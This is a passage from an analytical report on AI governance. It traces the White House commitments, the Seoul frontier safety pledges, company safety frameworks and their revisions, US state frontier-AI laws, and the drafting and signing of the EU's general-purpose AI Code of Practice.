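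Government pressure is a better explanation, at least for what happened next. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June 2026 the administration effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security. That month Trump also ordered officials to write a new voluntary framework, under which the government can examine the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its customers may not feel entirely free to refuse to take part. To find out whether companies would keep up the 2023 practices without such pressure, researchers would have to score the same companies for 2025, after Biden's order had ended and before the new framework existed.

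Companies again had a say in the White House's AI framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so companies may once more have agreed to what they were already doing.

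Outsiders can't check whether companies comply this time, because the White House decided not to publish the framework it finished in August 2026, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. The companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry still doesn't know which models the framework covers or which "trusted partners" will get early access to them. A small developer that was not at the meeting would have to decide, without having read the terms, whether to volunteer for a review.

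## The Seoul commitments: one pledge signed by Chinese and Western companies

Under the White House commitments, companies had to test their models for dangerous abilities but could still release a model that did badly. Ten months later, in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at the start of a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, many of which had made the White House commitments, had agreed to set a limit in advance on how much risk a model could pose. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that limit, it would not build or release the model. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China, and all agreed to the same text.

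### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledge. Its central promises form a sequence:

1. Assess each advanced model's risks, including before release.
2. Set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks below the thresholds.
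4. Say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company draws its line at a model that could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. If tests suggest a new model can do this, the company has to add protections, such as filters that block certain questions. If the filters are too easy to get around, the company can't release the model.

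Each company also had to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. A company could change its approach later, but had to announce the changes and explain them. A note to the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three signatories already had detailed frameworks: Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped to invent the idea of such frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working on the idea with METR in 2023. One aim was to make companies work urgently on protections by having them agree not to train a more capable model until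 the protections were ready.

The pledge therefore committed 13 companies to roughly what the other three were already doing. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, an OpenAI vice president welcomed it as a step towards wider use of practices like OpenAI's own. The text also repeats all eight White House commitments in slightly different words. Some companies had less to change than others, though the overlap doesn't show that companies drafted the pledge.

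### Three Chinese signatories

Sources give different numbers of Chinese signatories because the list grew. Zhipu was the only one in May 2024, although Singer reports that the pledge's creators had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined on February 7, 2025. MLex (2025) lists them as MiniMax and 01.AI from China and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

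The newcomers joined three days before the Paris summit, so they could hardly have written a framework by the deadline, but they could still publish one later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each signatory had published by December 2025, ten months after the summit.

| Home of the company | Signed | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
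| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight missing frameworks. Some accounts count six, because IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but neither document deals with severe risks from advanced models in the way the pledge requires.

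The situation seems not to have changed in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, was revised after February 2026 and still listed all three Chinese companies as missing. Zhang and colleagues reported the same at a conference in June 2026.

Only three signatories were Chinese, so chance could explain part of the difference. If eight of the 20 companies had failed to publish for reasons unrelated to nationality, three chosen at random would all be among those eight about one time in 20. France's Mistral and a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates also failed to publish.

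The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a small developer could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument is more plausible for Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft, than for Zhipu.

A more likely explanation is that nobody with power over the Chinese companies was asking for a framework. By July 2025, 18 companies had reported to AIIA on their domestic pledge, after a think tank under the industry ministry set them a deadline. The British and South Korean governments had no such power over Zhipu. If this is right, the Chinese companies' compliance depended on who was asking, which suggests they hadn't internalized the commitments. The American companies had their own reasons to please the governments behind the Seoul pledge, so their better record doesn't show that they believed in it more.

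Companies can also take safety precautions without publishing a framework or test results. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, though it had published no framework requiring this. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but kept the results private. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a company framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, neither of which had signed in Seoul. Under it, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs more protection, and crossing a "red line" can halt its development or release.

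The pledge probably led some companies to write frameworks. Seventeen of the eventual signatories had no framework when the governments announced the pledge, and nine of those had published one by the end of 2025. Leading companies that didn't sign, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, hadn't published one by then. But companies that were already willing to write a framework had the most reason to sign.

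### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks to see how much the companies had committed to, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

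The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the four areas between them for the first scoring, and two others checked their work.

| Company | Finding risks | Measuring risks | Reducing risks | Responsibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
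| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
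| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose demanding criteria, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher just by adopting each other's practices.

The three companies that had frameworks before the pledge scored an average of 29%, and the other nine averaged 16%. The gap might mean that companies take a rule more seriously when it is based on their own ideas, or equally that these three had more safety staff and an earlier interest in the problem. Google DeepMind, one of the three, scored below G42 and Meta. G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

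The study's main finding is that many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to check. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept, for example by naming a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Instead, they referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risk. Google DeepMind's framework allows for changes to its protections "if deemed necessary", so nobody could prove that the company had broken this promise. Most companies describe how they decide whether to release a model, but often don't make clear who could veto the decision.

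These gaps matter because the Seoul text called for thresholds that people could check. A company can publish the required framework and get credit for it while leaving itself free to do almost anything. That would be symbolic compliance. But vagueness isn't always a sign of bad faith, because engineers don't yet know how to measure some of these dangers, and a precise threshold can turn out to be wrong.

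Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores are weak evidence of conduct, because the researchers looked only at published documents. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety tests, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A draft of the framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking, and the final version, published in August 2025, didn't include them. Stelling and colleagues don't say why xAI removed the thresholds, but the episode shows how easily a company can change a rule when it also judges its own compliance.

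### What happened to the promises

The companies have revised their frameworks several times since the Seoul summit, while American politics has moved away from AI regulation. These revisions are therefore the best available test of whether the promises last when political pressure fades.

| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate reports on whether protections work | Limit on releasing risky models, if a rival has released a similar one |
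| Anthropic, May 2025 | – | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | More kinds of risk | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Promise to pause, and some future security requirements |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | More power for an oversight trust, and disclosure of redactions | Access to full risk reports for all staff with regular clearance |

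OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework could allow OpenAI to release even a "critical"-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. One careless company could then loosen everyone's limits, because each release would make the next easier to justify.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still rules out deploying a highly capable model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" its risks. The 2025 revision also introduced reports on how well the protections work. An internal safety group reviews these reports before advising managers. Fortune found that experts were divided on the update, though several praised the company for publishing it at all.

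Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of its safety framework that covered more kinds of risk and refined how the company assesses them. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only framework to cover all four risks they looked for: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

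Anthropic's framework has changed the most, and the company has explained its changes in the most detail. Anthropic had described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that commitment, but the February 2026 rewrite removed it.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It could not tell whether some models had reached the thresholds, because the tests were not good enough. Governments had become more interested in competition than in safety. And no company could provide on its own some of the protections needed for future models, such as security against the most capable government hackers. The company argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

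The old promise may have been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or a halt. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

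Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had switched on in May 2025 and described as affordable. It gave up its promise of stronger and more expensive measures later. Norms that engineers had already built into the product lasted better than commitments about what managers would do in a future crisis, though they also cost much less to keep.

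The rewrite also added useful checks. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to have an internal system that could find ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

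In certain cases, outside experts must review the risk reports, and they may publish their criticisms. This goes further than any commitment Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when no company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the annual outside check on the policy itself covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

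Anthropic's explanations meet the Seoul requirement to announce changes and give reasons. They are harder to reconcile with the promise not to build or release a model whose risk it can't reduce. The current policy requires a delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with an extremely capable model, or when all its close competitors have strong protections and it doesn't. In other cases, the company says it would strongly consider pausing.

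Anthropic has also been unusually open about breaking its own rules. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the time between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could extend its own deadline after missing it, which shows that it is not under much outside control.

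On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to improve safety and security, and perhaps for longer if progress was too slow, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). News reports differ on what it delayed. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general release, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refers to training.

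A delay like this is the kind of costly action that a published framework alone can't show. It also suggests that a company can hold back a release without a firm commitment to do so. But the cost is hard to judge, because *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Its managers may have been worried about the model, their reputation, or both.

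### From company policy to state law

American states began to require safety frameworks while companies were still revising theirs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

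New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical text. Zhang and colleagues report that the act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

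These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether, but they let the company decide much of what goes in it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the California law took effect. Fines for breaking commitments can even discourage companies from making precise ones. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to delay any model that passes a certain biology test, but has much less to enforce if the company promised only to take appropriate measures.

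Some companies have separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy, which Stelling and colleagues judged to be more comprehensive. The following May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework covering its duties under Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A separate legal document may be clearer, since each law defines its terms differently. But it could also let a company advertise one set of promises while facing legal risk only for another.

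### Teaching lawmakers or writing their own rules

Anthropic says its policy helped to inform the California and New York laws and the EU Code, and it counts them as a success of that policy. One reading is that companies taught lawmakers what works. Legislators in 2023 had little idea how to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. Companies tried out frameworks first and showed that some protections were practical, such as filters that block help with weapons. They also found problems that a law written from scratch might have contained. Anthropic learned, for example, that fixed thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

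The other reading is that companies set their own standard and lawmakers adopted it. The leading developers already had frameworks, so the new duty required little change from them. The California law doesn't set a maximum level of risk for all companies, so a company whose framework contains few commitments has little to comply with. The company also benefits from appearing to be regulated. But the fact that lawmakers like the companies' approach isn't enough to show regulatory capture.

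The details of the laws suggest a mixture of the two. States took the basic form from the companies, but added duties that most companies had not accepted voluntarily. Illinois's audits are the clearest example. In SaferAI's assessment, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only G42 and Anthropic scored above 50% for outside audits. If companies had written the law themselves, they would probably have left audits out.

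The audits could still be weak. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will pass a company that promised very little. To learn whether the framework protects the public, the auditor would also have to judge whether its thresholds make sense and whether the company tested its models properly. Companies might then have a reason to make their promises more precise, because vague ones would no longer be the easiest to defend.

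## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI was written

California's law lets each large developer decide most of what goes in its safety framework. The European Union also requires frameworks for the most advanced models, but it asked 13 independent experts to write the rules on what those frameworks must contain. Companies, campaigners and academics commented on successive drafts, and the experts attached notes explaining many of their changes. The notes are an unusually clear record of how safety rules change when companies help to shape them.

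### Why the AI Act needed a code

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

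The Act does not say which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain that lawmakers feared precise rules would soon be out of date and vague ones would leave companies unsure what to do. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but they can take up to three years. The duties applied from August 2, 2025, so the EU Code supplies the details instead.

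A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties. One that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that it has another adequate method of meeting them. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, expect regulators to look harder at companies that choose this route. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. After publishing the code, it promised signatories a one-year grace period for new models and more leniency on fines.

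Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company is obeying the law. Kutterer and Karathanasis suggest that some companies might not sign because they expect regulators to start with those that did. The Commission could counter this by giving the code "general validity", which might make it binding on every developer, though the Act doesn't define the term. These reasons to sign or refuse are unrelated to whether a company believes in the rules.

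### Who wrote the text

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical protections, and governance inside companies. It looked for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical protections.

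The process went as follows:

1. A public consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions.
2. On October 23, model developers attended a workshop of their own, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025).
3. The chairs published a first draft on November 14 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They received 354 responses.
4. A second draft followed on December 19, with comments due by January 15, 2025. It drew 336 responses.
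5. A third draft appeared on March 11, with comments due by March 30.
6. The Commission published the final code on July 10, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Only the chairs and vice-chairs could write the text. The AI Office gave them legal advice, and about 1,000 participants could comment in writing or at working group meetings. Companies therefore had less formal control than in China, where their staff sit on the groups that draft TC260's standards. But developers had separate workshops with the chairs throughout the process. Being able to refuse to sign the code also gave developers influence, because refusals would make it look like a failure. The chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so even a few refusals would matter a great deal.

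### What changed between the drafts

The table follows four provisions of the safety chapter from the first draft to the final code.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, and a systematic search for others |
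| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | If the model may add new risk, or the company lacks expertise | Unless the model is as safe as one already on the market | Similar to the third draft |
| Publishing safety reports | Yes, with redactions | Yes, or a similar document | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries, where necessary |
| Sending reports to the AI Office | Before release | By the time of release | By the time of release | At release or shortly after |

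The code's list of risks determines what companies have to look for. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated AI research part of the loss-of-control risk. The third moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration".

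*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, drew on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies argued, in identical words, for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks, and the change was made. So the two competitors had coordinated their lobbying on a small detail of the code.

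The chairs gave a legal reason for the move. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination doesn't clearly meet that test, since a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as the most advanced model. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some serious risks were better dealt with under other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

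Digital rights groups rejected this reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's introduction refers to international work on bias and discrimination. CDT also argued that advanced models make existing harms much worse because so many other products depend on them. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other groups warned that, as a result, outside testers would examine only the risks that the developer had chosen to identify.

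The law's text partly supports each side, so the change is not clear evidence of capture. The chairs could have reached their conclusion without help from Google or Microsoft. But the change did narrow the companies' duty, and the public is no longer guaranteed a check for a harm that is already common.

The final code partly reversed the change. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the code dropped the optional list and now requires companies to analyse systematically whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic. But discrimination did not return to the list by name, and Torchio and Goodger want a future revision to add it.

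### Outside testing

Companies had less success resisting outside tests. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reported that some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Developers said there were too few qualified testers, that the tests might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that compulsory testing could turn into a licensing system.

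The chairs responded by limiting the requirement for outside testing. For example, a company releasing a slightly cheaper version of a model already on the market didn't need an outside tester if it could show that the new version added no risk. Models that might be more dangerous still required one, but a company that searched in good faith and found no suitable tester could test the model itself and explain why.

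The third draft was more precise and in some ways stricter. A company had to make its best efforts to find qualified testers, for example by starting early or advertising publicly for at least two weeks. If it still found none, it had to treat the missing test as a source of extra risk when deciding whether to release the model. In return, the draft delayed the requirement until November 2025 and let companies turn down testers who wouldn't protect their trade secrets.

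The final code kept outside testing. Torchio and Goodger report that testers get free access to the most capable versions of a model. They also expect few companies to use the exemption for models that are no riskier than existing ones, because companies want to sell each new model as a major advance. That may be optimistic, since a model can be much better at writing software without being any better at helping someone make a weapon.

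Developers' participation seems to have improved the testing provision. The first draft called for "sufficient" testing but didn't say when testing was appropriate, which would have made the provision hard to enforce. Developers' objections led the chairs to specify which models needed a test and what to do if nobody could carry it out. Some developers wanted testing to be voluntary, but the chairs didn't agree to that.

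### Reports to the public and the regulator

The changes to reporting are easier to trace to companies. Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety frameworks and a safety report on each model, redacted to protect security and sensitive commercial information. Developers told the chairs that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft therefore let them publish something similar instead, such as the "system cards" that many of them already released with new models.

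The third draft went further, requiring companies to publish these documents only where doing so was necessary to assess and reduce risks. The chairs said this matched the Act more closely, but they also noted that publication was already common practice in the industry. They had therefore weakened the requirement below what many companies were already doing voluntarily. The final code asks for summaries.

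Companies also won a later deadline for sending a model's safety report to the regulator, the AI Office. At first, they would have had to send it before release. Developers worried that this would look like asking for permission, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous, because officials may not learn about a new hazard until the public already has the model.

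A third concession removed one of companies' checks on themselves. The second draft required developers to review, six months after each release, whether they had followed their own frameworks. Developers in particular complained about the paperwork, and the third draft dropped this review. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final version, still requires companies to reassess their frameworks if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate.

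Participation also made some duties stricter. Participants broadly agreed that companies should report serious incidents, and many wanted clearer deadlines. For example, the third draft gave companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report the theft of a model. Participants also said that 12 months was too short a time to keep incident records, and the chairs extended it to 36 months.

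The notes suggest that companies were most successful when they opposed sharing information about themselves with outsiders. They lost the argument over outside testing, and there is little sign that they weakened the rules on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The leading companies' own frameworks already covered those dangers, so the companies had less reason to oppose the rules.

The notes are limited as evidence because they refer to "providers" or "stakeholders" without naming anyone, so they don't show which company asked for what. They are also the drafters' own account, and drafters may prefer to say they were following the law rather than giving in to pressure. Some pressure also came from outside the drafting process, as in April 2025, when the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

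The last round of drafting is the hardest to follow, because the chairs did not publish similar notes with the final code. In that round they removed a promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the AI Office about systemic risks. The final text refers only to the EU's existing law on whistleblowers, which Soder and Prović say probably wouldn't protect staff in the United States, where many leading developers are based.

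The chairs seem to have thought that whistleblowers needed more help. In a statement published with the final chapter, they called the current legal protections limited and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for reports. They may have concluded that a voluntary code was the wrong place for such protections, or lost the argument.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accuse the Commission of giving large technology companies a structural advantage. Their best evidence concerns the workshops. Fifteen of those invited, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organizations had no access to the workshops. Insiders said these organizations never received the minutes either, although the organizers had promised to share them.

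Everyone else had to rely on the working group meetings, where participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. One participant from the European Writers' Council asked for a list of the other participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up to find allies. Campaigners got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, and one recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

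The investigation also found that the outside consultants supporting the AI Office had commercial ties to developers. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another member of the team, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments. Consultants in that role could play down inconvenient comments, but the investigation gives no example of this.

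Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) make a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They write that in the final months the Commission held one-to-one meetings with a few leading American companies and let only those companies see the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, and Oueslati works on EU policy for a think tank, so both were well placed to hear about such meetings. But their article is an opinion piece and gives no dates or documents.

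Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission was open at first but became much less so around the time of the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still conclude that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully and that the final code is an acceptable compromise.

Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why the Commission might have given in. Some officials had come to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. A campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign." The Act allows the Commission to approve a code, or write common rules itself, without any company's signature. But using that power would have meant a public fight with the companies and probably with the US government.

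### The replies

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to believe, because the chairs themselves list the developers' workshops among the main features of the process.

A better defence is that the drafters needed information only developers had. An academic can propose a test for dangerous abilities, but a developer knows how long it takes to run and when in training it would be useful. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. These points justify technical meetings with developers but don't explain why the other participants couldn't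 read the minutes.

Companies also complained that they had too little influence. Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In July 2025, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act and the code. If companies had controlled the drafting, they would presumably have liked the result better. But complaints are weak evidence that a rule is strict, because companies have reason to complain about any rule they hope to soften further. Nemitz and Oueslati note that carmakers have often called new emission limits impossible and then met them.

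Campaigners also got some of what they wanted. Many participants from outside the industry had pressed for compulsory external testing, and the final code kept it. The final code also dropped the optional list of risks, which civil society groups had attacked in their joint letter. Small companies and civil society groups had asked for a reference to the whistleblower law. The final chapter includes one, but the reference adds nothing to workers' existing rights.

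Developers had better access than anyone else, and several changes they asked for made it harder for the public or the regulator to see what developers were doing. But the evidence doesn't show that they captured the whole code, which still demands more than companies had promised before. The Seoul commitments, for example, let companies decide what to test and when to report it. The code has fixed requirements for both, and the Commission can fine companies that break the law behind it.

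### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. When Google signed, its representative Kent Walker warned that the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code. It had announced this in February 2025, months before the text was final, which suggests that the refusal was partly a political gesture. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, later said the code's "over-reach" would hold back advanced AI in Europe.

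Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. It objected to the rest of the code, especially the copyright rules. This fits what an insider told Corporate Europe Observatory, that companies' resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The safety chapter builds on frameworks the leading developers had already written, whereas the copyright chapter threatened their supply of training data.

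The copyright rules also became weaker during drafting. The first draft required developers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before using another company's dataset. By the third, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data had been collected lawfully. Torchio and Goodger say the final rules cover little beyond data that companies gather by automatically copying websites, and doubt that the rules will make much difference.

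Whether a company signed the code is an imperfect guide to how careful it is. Meta refused to sign, although it scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind and Microsoft in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, described in the previous section. xAI scored lower than all three but accepted the safety chapter.

### The earlier code on disinformation

The chairs said they had drawn on the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which shows what can happen to a voluntary code after companies sign it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to the first version in 2018. The companies wrote those commitments themselves, whereas independent experts wrote the AI code. The commitments included labelling political adverts, removing fake accounts and reporting on progress.

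In 2020 the Commission found that companies were applying the EU's disinformation code inconsistently and supplying too little comparable data for anyone to judge whether it worked. A stronger version in 2022 had more detailed commitments and required regular reports with figures for individual countries. Twitter's first report under the new version, in early 2023, contained little data. Twitter left the code that May, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company.

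Companies could also drop parts of the code without leaving it. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not carry out the commitments on fact-checking. At the time, the Commission was about to give the code a formal role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

That change took effect in July 2025. Very large platforms already had a legal duty to reduce the risks they pose to society, and following the code became one recognized way to do so. Outside auditors now check each year whether the platforms that signed are keeping their commitments. A platform can still leave the code, as Twitter did, but it remains bound by the law.

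## What signatories of the EU code did once it could be enforced

The EU's disinformation code existed for almost seven years before it gained a formal role in law. AI companies had much less time to get used to the EU Code. Their duties under the AI Act began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models and fine developers. Comparing signatories' conduct before and after the Commission gained these powers should show whether they kept their promises when no one could punish them. But several companies disclosed alarming incidents in the summer of 2026, so any later change could be due to the new powers, the incidents or something else.

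### The year before enforcement

Of the six best-known signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and Mistral had not. The EU code explains little of this, because all six had already promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, and Meta, which refused to sign the code, had also published one. Mistral may still have complied, since the code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

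The clearest adaptation to the code was the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI explains how its practices align with the code. This helps a regulator find relevant information, but a company can explain how its practices fit a rule without changing any of them. A safety test that OpenAI began running because of the code would be better evidence that the code changed its practices.

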